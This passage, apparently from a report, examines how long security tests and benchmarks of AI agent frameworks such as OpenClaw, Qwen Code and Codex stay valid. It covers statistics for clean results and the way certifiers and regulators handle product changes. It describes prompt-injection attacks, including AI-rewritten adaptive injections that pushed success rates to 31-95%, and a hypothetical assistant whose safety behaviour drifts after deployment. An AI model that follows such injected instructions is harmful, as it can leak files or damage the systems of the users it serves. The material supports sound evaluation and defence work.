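These rates may be higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve, because the test cases came from an automated search for attacks. The tests could also have taken place some months before October. Ash's success against at least 14 kinds of injection shows how much the outcome depends on the attack and the model. The weakness has lasted through many releases, but a particular attack success rate is unlikely to last as long.

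A design flaw may not be permanent either. Pirch and colleagues argue that developers could reduce many of the risks with methods that operating systems have used for decades. In all four agents, for instance, the code controlling file access ran with the same privileges as the code processing incoming text. Separating the two would limit the damage from a successful injection, even if the model still could not detect it.

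None of this later work repeats an earlier assessment's attacks on a newer version, the way the Qwen Code researchers repeated their programming tasks. These studies therefore don't show whether prompt injection has become much harder or easier since February.

### One closely watched project

OpenClaw is unusual. GitHub calls it the fastest-growing project in its history, and companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent have helped with its security. This attention led to many assessments and brought in people to act on them. Most other frameworks have fewer assessments and fewer people working on security, so their flaws may take longer to find and fix.

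The wider results of Patch the Planet show that a full set of repairs is unusual. Trail of Bits lists 2,055 reported issues across 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of them, and 67% still had no patch. Some of the reports were probably recent, so the final share with accepted patches will be higher. But in a project with few maintainers, an old audit could stay accurate for a long time because nobody has fixed the issues it found.

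OpenClaw's old flaws may also survive in other products. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), companies often model their own agents on open-source projects like OpenClaw or copy the code directly. The paper came out in May but analyzes OpenClaw code from February, and most OpenClaw users had probably updated to newer versions by the time it was published. For a product based on a February copy, the analysis might be more accurate than any later audit of OpenClaw, depending on which fixes the company had adopted since.

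## What a dated assessment can and cannot claim

A test or audit describes one configuration at one time, and later releases don't make that description false. Readers make mistakes when they apply the finding to a version or setup that wasn't assessed, such as the current release. *AgentEval* (2026), a proposed system for assessing agents, keeps old judgements on record but flags those that no longer support present use.

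### The transfer premise

A reader who applies a result to a later version of an agent framework assumes that nothing relevant to the result has changed. That assumption needs its own evidence. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, discusses the same issue as "temporal validity".

Testing the old version more thoroughly doesn't show whether the results will hold for the next one. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the claim that emeralds are green, but also the claim that they are "grue", which means green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date can't settle which claim is true. Similarly, a thousand blocked attacks on one version fit both "this framework blocks the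 attack" and "this framework blocks the attack until the next release".

Reynolds proposes comparing five things before applying a result to a new situation: the object, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the Qwen Code experiment, the object was one version with one model, the cases were bug reports from Python projects, the conditions included a ten-minute limit, and the outcome was whether the project's tests passed. Nearly all of these are different for a developer who uses a newer version and another model to add features to a JavaScript program. Applying the result to that developer's work requires a reason to think it holds despite each difference, and the unchanged product name isn't a sufficient reason.

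Several kinds of evidence can support the premise:

- A comparison of the code can show that the developers left the relevant parts alone. This works well for a missing check in one file, but poorly for a benchmark score, because the model responds to the whole prompt.
- Knowledge of the cause can narrow the search. An auditor who knows that a flaw comes from comparing usernames can look for that comparison in the new code.
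- A record of rechecks can show that the finding held through similar changes before.
- A new test on the later version is the most direct evidence. It replaces the old result, so the reader no longer needs the premise.

Reliability engineers sometimes use a weaker premise. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes work on replacement systems in which the old system's record can support a claim about the new one if evidence suggests that the new one is "no worse". The method uses the most pessimistic result from all the sets of starting beliefs that fit what the assessor is prepared to state. But the assessor still needs evidence for "no worse", and a project's own checks may not supply it, as the jump in token use in Qwen Code 0.1.5 showed.

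How hard the premise is to defend depends on the kind of finding.

### A flaw exists

One working attack proves that the tested version has a flaw. A new release makes that finding out of date only if it changes the faulty code or something else the attack needs. The gap in OpenClaw's safe-command rules that became public on 19 February, for example, affected every version before 2026.2.19. Until someone shows that a release has made such a change, readers should assume that the flaw is still there.

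Anyone running an affected version can rely on an assessment's finding of a flaw, however old the assessment is, and so can a company whose product contains a copy of the affected code. To show that a new version no longer has the flaw, a tester has to repeat the attack, preferably with variants, and see it fail. An advisory that lists the flaw as fixed is weaker evidence, because some fixes don't work.

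Matching a flaw to a version can also go wrong. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that AI projects often use irregular version labels, such as the build number b7824, the development label 2.3.dev or a "latest" tag that moves with each release. Programs that expect ordinary version numbers may stop with an error or misjudge whether a flaw applies. The researchers' scanner therefore distinguishes among verified findings, findings based on a version number and inferred findings.

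### No flaw was found

A clean result is harder to carry over, because it proves little even about the tested version. In their April test, Wang and colleagues never managed to send data out of OpenClaw when it used GPT-5.4-Mini. The attack could still work some of the time, and a short calculation shows how often:

1. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n.
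2. If p is so large that this chance is below 5%, a clean result would be surprising. The limit is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).
3. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for n above about 30 the limit is close to 3/n.

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, gives exact figures. Putting the limit below 10% takes 29 clean trials, below 1% takes 299, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. The categories in the April test had about 16 attacks on average. With 16 clean attempts the limit is 17%, so the attack could still work about one time in six.

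The rule applies only to the tested version and to attacks like those in the test, and it assumes independent trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that testers often write many prompts from one template, so the results tend to be correlated. If 520 independent prompts produced no harmful replies, the limit would be 0.57%. If the prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to only about 150 independent prompts, and the limit would be about 2%. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one in response to the last reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

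That one trial can still be valuable. Kaur gives the example of an attack procedure that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the attack fails once, that result is nine times as likely from an acceptable system as from an unsafe one. A fixed set of prompts might need about 4,400 entries to provide the same evidence about a rare harm. But testers can estimate the 90% figure only by trying the procedure on a system they know is vulnerable (a positive control). Kaur found that AI companies almost never report the results of such checks.

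An audit has no sample size, because reading code is not a series of random trials. Trail of Bits found no critical flaws in OpenClaw, but no formula can turn that result into an upper limit on how many exist. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. Readers of an audit could similarly ask which parts of the code the auditors examined, with what tools and for how many days.

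Any new release may add code that the testers never saw, so a test that finds no problems directly helps only people who run the tested configuration and face similar attacks. A single success disproves the claim that an attack never works, but not the claim that it works less than 17% of the time.

### A rate

A benchmark score rarely becomes completely wrong. Most releases of an established framework change the true rate only slightly, so a reader can still use the old figure with a wider margin of error.

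For Qwen Code, the earlier calculations gave a standard error of about 6 percentage points for one release's score on similar tasks, and a standard deviation of about 3 points between the releases' true rates. If those rates vary around a steady average, applying one release's score to a later release raises the standard error only to about 7 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from using only 50 tasks, so it was already present on the day of the test.

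Someone who wants only a rough idea of what an agent can do may rely on an old score for some time. The score would no longer be a reliable guide if a repeat test gave a result well outside the wider margin of error that a rough estimate allows, or if a new release had a serious bug.

Attack success rates need more caution because, as Kaur points out, they depend not only on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the type of attacker and the choice of test cases. If scorers start counting borderline replies as harmful, the rate rises even if the software hasn't changed.

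### A ranking

The differences between ranked products are often small, so a new release of any one of them can change the order. According to Zhang and colleagues, adding one search tool to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The tool added only about two points to each model's score.

Even the format of a web page can affect how models rank. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models detect prompt injections, using pages based mostly on attacks that a browser agent had met on real websites. GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 when the pages were in HTML, but worse than both when the same pages were in Markdown. The three models were within about one point of each other in each format. A framework update that changed the format in which pages reach the model could therefore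 reverse their order. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, ranked first among the general-purpose models in all three text formats tested.

Ranking two models by safety takes more testing than showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. Showing that a single model's rate is below 1% takes 299 prompts, provided none of them produces a harmful response.

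A buyer can rely on an old ranking if the gap between the frameworks was much larger than the usual change between releases. Otherwise, the ranking is useful mainly for choosing which frameworks to retest.

### A property of the design

Findings about a framework's architecture, such as the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in OpenClaw and similar agents, usually stay valid longest because routine releases fix bugs without changing the architecture. These findings also apply to untested frameworks with the same design, but they don't provide an attack success rate. For such a finding to stop applying, the developers would have to redesign the system, and a reader would have to confirm the change from the new design.

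Favourable claims about a design deserve less trust. A safeguard works only if the developers have built it correctly and left no way around it, whereas an attacker can use a weakness in the design as a starting point. MCP tools, for example, leave a gap in the Codex sandbox. Reynolds recounts that sellers advertised legal research tools as free of invented answers because the tools drew on reliable databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two of the tools in a 2025 study, each gave invented answers to more than 17% of queries.

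### How long a finding lasts

If each release independently has probability r of invalidating a finding, the probability that the finding still holds after n releases is (1 − r)^n. The table uses three release counts from earlier: Qwen Code's stable releases in 90 days (19), its stable releases over the seven-month lag in the opening example (45), and all Codex releases in 90 days, including test builds (159).

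| Chance that one release ends the finding (r) | Survives 19 releases | Survives 45 releases | Survives 159 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 1% | 83% | 64% | 20% |
| 5% | 38% | 10% | under 0.1% |

Nobody knows the true value of r. To measure it, researchers would have to recheck the same findings on every release, and so far they have done this only for a few benchmark results. Even if a finding held in all 35 releases of a version sweep, which makes 34 steps without a change, r could still be as high as 8.4%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. At that rate, the finding would have a 19% chance of holding through the next 19 releases.

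The value of r also depends on what counts as a release. Ordinary Codex users receive the changes from those 159 builds in 13 to 21 stable versions. If a finding has a 20% chance of surviving the whole period, r is 1% per build but 7% to 12% per stable version.

The chance that a release makes a finding out of date, r, also varies by component. A finding about one old file might last for years, while one about the wording of the system prompt might last a week. An average r hides this difference. If half of all findings never go out of date and the other half have an r of 2%, the average is 1%. But because the findings most likely to go out of date do so early, 52% survive 159 releases, compared with 20% if every finding had an r of 1%.

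Releases are also not independent of each other. An audit leads to a burst of fixes in one area, and a rewrite such as OpenClaw 2.0 can make many findings out of date at once. A finding can also become true again, as happened when OpenAI reversed a change to Codex's approval rules after one day.

The formula still helps show how small risks add up. Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, so that a change prompts a recheck only where it matters. Under the suggested defaults, a small patch to a relevant but non-critical component does not affect the evidence, so even 159 such patches would not prompt a recheck. If each had a 0.1% chance of invalidating the finding, the total risk would be 15%. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model this build-up and advises organisations to set a limit on it.

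Rankings are especially likely to be out of date. If each of ten products has an 83% chance of being unchanged in the relevant respect, and their developers work independently, the chance that all ten are unchanged is about 15%.

### Three causes of ageing

A finding can go out of date because the software changes, as discussed so far, but also because attacks or tests improve or people use the software differently. Pinning a framework to one version prevents only changes to the framework itself, since the company that hosts the model can still change the model.

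Chen and colleagues show how much an agent's measured resistance can depend on the strength of the attacks. They tested agents based on seven models on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. The researchers then used AI models to rewrite each failed injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rate to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi K2. Kimi K2 had looked almost as resistant as GPT-5.5 to the original attacks but was the most vulnerable of the seven to the rewritten ones.

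More attempts explain part of the increase. If each attempt with the original text had an independent 0.49% chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed against GPT-5.5 on about 27% of tasks. The rest of the rise to 65% probably came from the rewriting. For Sonnet 5, repetition alone could account for the whole increase. The experiment compares levels of effort, not dates, but it shows that an old clean result can fail to hold when attackers put in more work than the testers did.

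The way an agent is used can change while the software and the attacks stay the same. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, lists accumulated memory and a shift in the agent's workload among the ways evidence can go stale without the system failing a test. An assistant installed to summarise public web pages might, six months later, handle the family's bank statements, and the same prompt injection would then do far more damage. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) adds that people change their behaviour in response to an AI system, so evidence loses its value at different speeds in different places.

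A test may not match real use even when it is first run. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result gives no upper bound on how often harm occurs in practice.

### Whether one-time tests give false assurance

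Some researchers consider one-time testing misleading for systems that keep changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate reason, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the test report no longer matches the assistant's behavior. The post calls for evaluations to state how long they remain valid and what should trigger a new one.

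Kaur defends dated results, provided that testers state the results' limits. Drug regulators learned from disasters such as thalidomide that small trials can miss serious harm, but they kept running trials and worked out how much each one could prove. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than one observed harm for judging whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%.

The next update is a poor guide to when an assessment of an agent framework stops being valid. The Oxford post is right that a report can outlive the system it describes, but it treats an evaluation of a model that doesn't learn from its users as valid until the next update. Applied to frameworks, this rule would discard a Qwen Code score within days, although resolve rates showed no clear trend over 35 releases. The rule can also treat a result as valid for too long, because better attacks can undermine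 it without an update. The post also leaves out memory because it doesn't change the model's weights, but an agent's stored notes can change how the agent behaves.

Kaur's argument is sound for the tested system, but it concerns the size of a test, not its age. SecurityWeek's February statement about OpenClaw was carefully limited but still a poor guide two days later. When a harm is rare, the test must be so large that it can go out of date before it ends. Testers need almost 30,000 trials without the harm to show that it occurs less than once in 10,000. Run one after another at ten minutes each, those trials would take about 208 days, and Qwen Code would have about 45 stable releases in that time. Testers could run many trials at once, but they would have to pay for them again whenever a release made the result doubtful.

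The critics are therefore closest to right about clean security results, especially for rare harms and determined attackers. Kaur's position is stronger for known flaws, design weaknesses and rough capability scores. Believing an outdated clean result is also the more serious mistake, because it may leave an agent open to attack, whereas believing an outdated report of a flaw wastes an hour of checking.

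### Wording a bounded finding

Suppose a team tests OpenClaw and concludes: "OpenClaw resists prompt injection." The sentence names no version, model or type of attack, so nobody can tell when it stops being true. With invented details, a bounded version could read:

> From 7 to 11 September 2026, an outside team tested OpenClaw 2026.8.1 on Linux with GPT-5.4-Mini, the sandbox on, other settings at their defaults, no added plugins and an empty memory. The agent read 300 web pages once each, and each page contained a different hidden instruction to send a private file to an outside address. The team wrote all the instructions in advance. No file left the machine. If the trials were independent, the success rate for attacks of this kind was below 1%, with 95% confidence. The same attacks succeeded in 123 of 300 trials against a deliberately weakened configuration. The test did not cover email,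 other versions or attacks adapted to the agent's replies. The team advises a new test after any change to the model, browser tool or approval rules, and a review by 11 December 2026.

The wording draws on Kaur's reporting template and Srivastava's proposed record for dated evidence. A bounded finding should contain these fields:

- the specific harm and what the attacker can do;
- the full configuration, including the exact framework version, model, plugins, settings, permissions, memory and environment;
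- the dates of the test, who ran it and any ties they have to the project;
- the method, including whether the attacks adapted to the agent, and the versions of the test set and scoring rules;
- what counts as one trial, the number of trials and the number of successful attacks;
- the confidence limit and the assumptions behind it;
- the result of a positive control;
- what the test left out;
- the changes that call for a new test, and a review date.

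Recording the version of the scoring rules helps to show whether an assessment is out of date because the software changed or because the rules did. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses a fixed copy of the software and a fixed version of the rules. If a later assessment gives a different result and only one of these has changed, that change explains the difference.

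Testers already have the information for most of these fields and only need to report it better. In nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate given with the exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

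## How experts, certifiers and regulators treat products that change

A bounded finding lists the changes that call for a new test, but someone still has to decide whether a particular update contains one. These are material changes, meaning changes whose size or location is such that nobody should rely on the earlier finding without a new check. Certifiers and regulators have long had to make this decision for other products, and their rules show what it requires and why it is hard to make for agent frameworks.

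### What people who assess AI systems report

For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues interviewed 26 experts about how changes in AI systems interfere with assessing them. Fourteen were technical staff in industry, such as data scientists and machine learning engineers; eight were researchers; and four assessed or audited AI systems. The team labelled 529 passages from the 25 interviews by topic, grouped the labels, and compared the groups across interviews until new interviews added nothing.

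The experts described systems that change by accident, through occasional updates, or by design because they keep learning while in use. From their accounts, the researchers drew eight consequences for assessment:

1. Assessors struggle to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones, because they can't foresee what a system will learn from new data.
2. They can do little to test for changes in the outside world, since the data from those changes doesn't exist yet.
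3. They often can't explain why a system behaves differently, which makes it hard to reassess.
4. Rare cases may appear only after the assessment. One system that detected illnesses from people's steps did well in testing but later failed on someone whose rare illness affected their movements.
5. Human bias can return after developers have removed it.
6. A result from one region or organisation may not hold in another.
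7. An assessment can lose its validity because users or conditions change, even if the system does not.
8. Some systems are meant to change all the time, so a rule that requires reassessment only after a "substantial" change doesn't suit them.

In their seventh point, Brecker and colleagues advise against the common practice of issuing certificates for a fixed period, at least for AI systems. Certificates under the EU's data protection law, for example, can last three years if the system doesn't change substantially. The researchers recommend setting a period for each AI system, based on how quickly its surroundings change. They give the example of Instacart, a grocery delivery service that used a model to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 because the pandemic had changed what people bought.

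Interviews are a good way to find out which problems practitioners face and how they explain them, but they can't show how often the problems occur or how much they distort results. This study also didn't test any assessment method. Most of the interviewees worked in Europe, and only four were assessors. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, and the paper came out three years later, in the month OpenClaw first appeared.

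The researchers were mainly concerned with systems that learn by themselves. They contrasted these with ordinary software, whose developers know what they intend to change and test it before release. The first problem on the list also applies to agent frameworks, even though these change as ordinary software does, through versions that people publish. The developers of Qwen Code 0.1.5 knew what they had changed, but their checks still missed the jump in token use.

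### An imagined update

Suppose an agent framework can read documents and write summaries but cannot run commands. Its next version adds a tool that gives the model access to the command shell. This might take little code, perhaps a short description of the tool for the model and a function that passes commands to the operating system, but it greatly increases the risk. Instructions hidden in a document could previously spoil a summary. Now they could also lead the agent to delete files or send them to a stranger.

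### Common Criteria: a certificate for one version

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The developer lists the product's security claims in a document called the security target, an independent laboratory checks them, and a national authority issues the certificate. The certificate covers only the versions and configurations in the security target. *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a short guide from the Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF), explains that the certificate no longer applies if a product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1.

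Developers can extend a certificate to a new version through a procedure called assurance continuity. The rules in CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the board that maintains the standard, involve these steps:

1. The developer lists every change since the certified version.
2. For each change, the developer works out which evidence from the original evaluation it affects, such as the design documents, the test records or the analysis of vulnerabilities. The developer updates that evidence and tests the new version.
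3. The developer sends the results, in an impact analysis report, to the authority that issued the certificate.
4. The authority decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public listing. If they are major, a laboratory must evaluate the product again, reusing old results where they still apply, and the authority issues a new certificate.

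Whether a change counts as minor or major depends on how it affects the grounds for trusting the product, not on how much code it alters. A new product name is minor, a change to the claimed security functions is major, and a bug fix can be either. CCDB acknowledges that no fixed method separates minor changes from major ones.

Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of a later edition, lets developers keep adding versions until the original certificate expires, instead of for about two years. But it requires a new evaluation when a series of minor changes has a large combined effect. IPA, which runs Japan's scheme, tells developers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the one originally certified. This helps catch the build-up of small risks that Srivastava's method for dated evidence leaves out.

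The procedure applies even to very small updates. CCEVS, the US scheme, lists a March 2025 impact analysis for the security product CertAgent/Dhuma, which had gone from patch level 0.3 to 0.4 of version 8.0.

Extending a certificate to a new version gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. To get that assurance, the certificate holder can ask the laboratory to test the unchanged product against current attacks. If the product passes and the holder agrees to publish the report, the authority extends the certificate's validity. If it fails, the holder can keep the certificate only by letting the authority publish the lower level of resistance the product reached.

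Adding the shell tool would almost certainly be a major change. The developer would have to add claims about which commands the agent may run and who must approve them, and a laboratory would have to check those claims. IPA also says that developers should not use the simpler procedure for new functions. Changes outside the evaluated part of a product are usually minor if the connection between that part and the rest stays the same. A developer might therefore try to avoid a new evaluation by leaving the tool out of the certified configuration, but the certificate would then be of no use to anyone who turned the tool on.

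### The FDA: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI programs that help to diagnose or treat disease. Manufacturers generally need a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Those that keep improving their AI software would therefore have to apply repeatedly. The FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in 2019, and Congress authorised it in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

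The manufacturer submits the plan with the application for the device itself. The guidance in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 edition keeps:

- a description of each planned change, including whether it will happen automatically, how often, and whether it will be the same on every device;
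- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, with the results that each one must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the tests will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided each one passes its tests. A plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain a model on more data of the same kind, or to accept images from another make of scanner. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may be selling the device illegally. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

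Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international group of regulators finalised similar principles for medical software in August 2026. The group expects predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to get improved products to patients sooner, but warns that they make the first application more complex for both applicants and regulators.

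So far, few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. They found that manufacturers with different levels of experience could get one authorised, so inexperience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers concluded that "there remain unidentified barriers" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

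If the imagined framework were part of a medical device that summarised patients' records, the manufacturer would probably need a new authorisation to release the shell tool unless the plan already listed it, because a wrong command could alter or delete a record. Listing the tool in advance would be difficult too. Shell access lets an agent do almost anything that its account on the machine permits, so the manufacturer could not describe the change narrowly or test every use. A tool that ran one fixed command, such as converting a scanned letter into text, would have a much better chance of being accepted in the plan.

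### The EU AI Act: substantial modification

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The requirements include accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

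Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects either the system's compliance with the requirements or the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance don't count. This resembles the FDA's plans, but often no outside body has to approve the list of changes. Providers of hiring tools, for example, do the assessment themselves.

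These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, it postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Suppose a company uses the imagined framework in a product that summarises job applications and ranks the candidates. From December 2027, adding the shell tool would probably count as a substantial modification if the company had not planned for it. The product's purpose would stay the same, but the tool would affect cybersecurity, because an applicant could hide a command in a CV, and human oversight, because the agent could act before a person had checked its work. If the company had planned the tool from the start, it could argue that no new assessment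 was necessary, but its first assessment should then have covered the risk.

The same update wouldn't have this consequence for a programmer who uses the framework to summarise bug reports, because that use isn't high-risk. The Act also exempts most free and open-source AI systems unless someone puts them on the market for a high-risk or otherwise regulated use. So a volunteer project could publish the shell tool without any assessment, and the company that built the hiring product would have to decide whether the update was substantial.

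### Why agent frameworks fit these schemes badly

All three schemes work best when one responsible manufacturer makes a bounded change and has time for a review. An open-source framework with several releases a week often meets none of these conditions.

CCDB states that its procedure assumes an appropriate level of trust in the developer and the developer's evidence. The FDA requires manufacturers to follow a quality system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and changing a device. Many contributors to OpenClaw 2.0, however, were new to the project. The maintainers could take responsibility for the changes they accept, as manufacturers do for parts from suppliers. But they can't do this for the whole configuration, because owners choose the model and add third-party plugins and skills. The EU makes the company behind a high-risk product responsible. That company knows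 its own configuration, but it may not know why an outside contributor changed a line in the framework.

The second condition fails because a framework's developers often can't tell what a change will affect. The Common Criteria procedure relies on tracing each change to the evidence it affects, but a new sentence in the system prompt can affect anything the model does. An accurate impact analysis might have to list every behavioural test as affected, which would make nearly every release a major change. But when a change such as a replaced model arrives without a new version, nothing prompts anyone to write a report.

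Time is the most obvious obstacle. Qwen Code has about 1.5 stable releases a week, or 78 a year. If a developer and a certification authority together needed only one week to write and review each impact analysis, they would finish 52 a year and fall 26 behind. The developer could instead cover a month's releases in one report, but would have to describe hundreds of commits, whose combined effect is more likely to be major. Meanwhile, most users would be running versions that the certificate didn't cover.

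Delaying an update is also dangerous when it fixes a security flaw. An OpenClaw owner who waited for each repaired version to pass review would have spent much of early 2026 running versions with publicly known flaws, while one who updated at once would have had no valid certificate. The FDA's approach avoids this conflict for changes the manufacturer can foresee, but nobody can list unknown flaws and their repairs in advance.

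### Certifying how a developer makes changes

People who work in certification know about the conflict between certificates and patches. *Proposal for new SAR components and Packages in CC for Patch Management*, from the industry working group ISCI WG1, would add patch management requirements to Common Criteria. Some would apply to the certification of products and others to that of development sites. Evaluators would examine how a developer produces and delivers patches, as well as the product.

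The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations' basic security measures. Under the changes for April 2026 in IASME's *Important Update*, the certificate describes the organisation on the date of issue. A board member or director must also sign a statement that the organisation is responsible for staying compliant throughout the certification period. This commits the organisation to keeping its systems secure as they change, but isn't evidence that it will succeed.

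Certifying how developers change an agent framework is more realistic than certifying every version. An evaluator could check whether the maintainers review each change to the permission code, repeat old attacks before a release and publish advisories promptly. A good result would justify some confidence that they will fix flaws quickly. It would justify much less confidence that the next version resists prompt injection, because a change can go through every required step and still have an effect nobody tested for.

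### Guidance on retesting agents

An organisation that uses an agent can retest it without waiting for the developer or a certifier. An addendum to the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires government agencies that use agents to evaluate them continuously, and to review and revalidate them periodically. Agencies must check that an agent stays within its access limits, chooses the right tool and gives that tool accurate inputs. They must also test how the agent stores and retrieves memories, which an assessment of a clean installation would not cover.

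These requirements cover most of a configuration, but they don't specify how often to retest or which changes should prompt a new test. An agency that received the hypothetical update would eventually have to evaluate how the agent uses the shell tool, but the standard doesn't require it to do so before staff start using the new version.

Microsoft, which sells such testing, is more specific. Its *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests simulated attacks every quarter on high-risk agents and twice a year on others, with extra tests after significant changes such as a model upgrade or a new MCP tool. Each round should repeat the original attacks and add newly discovered ones, to reveal both faults in the new version and weaknesses that were there all along. Microsoft presents the quarterly interval as a reasonable starting point rather than an experimental result.

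At Codex's release pace, a quarterly schedule alone would leave most stable versions untested, so the extra tests matter more than the interval. Adding the shell tool would be an obvious reason for an extra test, because the release notes would announce it. A rewritten system prompt or a new rule for shortening the history could also weaken an agent's defences, but an organisation that looked only for new models and tools would miss these changes.

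## Ways of keeping an assessment current

Quarterly testing leaves gaps, but few organisations would have the resources to repeat a full assessment for every release. They can narrow these gaps by changing the software less often or by focusing each round of testing on what has changed. Either way, someone has to keep the report up to date between rounds.

### Pinning and long-term support

The easiest method is to stop the software from changing. The owner installs the version that the assessor tested, turns off automatic updates, and fixes the versions of the plugins and, where the provider allows it, the model. The assessment then still applies to the installed software.

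Pinning also protects users from bad releases. OpenClaw had two in one week in April 2026. According to OpenClaw, the trouble started around version 2026.4.24 and was obvious by version 2026.4.29. The gateway slowed down, the Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp connections got worse, and some installations kept trying to repair the software packages their plugins needed. Some users went back to older versions. The developers had been moving optional functions out of the core program, partly because recent attacks on shared software packages had shown the danger of depending on many of them. The move was half finished for a few releases, during which the repairs ran whenever the program started or updated.

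Users who stayed on an earlier version avoided these problems but missed security fixes, since each troubled release contained at least one. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53856* (2026) describes unsafe file permissions in versions before 2026.4.24, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* (2026) describes a way to bypass the authorisation checks in versions before 2026.4.29. Going back to a version older than both releases reintroduced both flaws.

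An older version can also be safer. CraftedSignal, a security news feed, lists a high-severity flaw that first appeared in a test build of version 2026.5.14 and lasted until version 2026.5.27, so a copy pinned to version 2026.5.2 never had it. But many OpenClaw advisories cover every version before the fix, and the project published more than four advisories a day in late April and early May. At that rate, a copy pinned for a month could have missed the fixes for well over a hundred published flaws.

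Pinning a version becomes riskier once a flaw in it is public. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an attack in which a malicious web page could take control of a user's agent. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, in late January. The details became public on 3 February, which made anyone still using an older version easier to attack. For a later flaw, which let websites guess an agent's password, the developers had a patch within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance*. Anyone who pins a version should therefore check for new advisories daily and decide in advance how serious a flaw must be before they upgrade.

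A long-term-support release is a compromise, because it receives fixes but few new features. OpenClaw promised one after the April trouble and introduced its extended-stable channel that summer as a step towards full long-term support. According to OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS*, a new line starts each month, based on the previous month's releases, and is supported until the next one starts. If the channel had existed in late April, its users would have been on a March version with added fixes and would probably have avoided the worst of the trouble.

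The extended-stable channel gives assessors only 12 lines a year to follow. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or about 168 a year. But a three-week audit of one line still leaves only about a week before the next, which adds a month of ordinary development. The channel also leaves out the phone and desktop apps and the skills marketplace.

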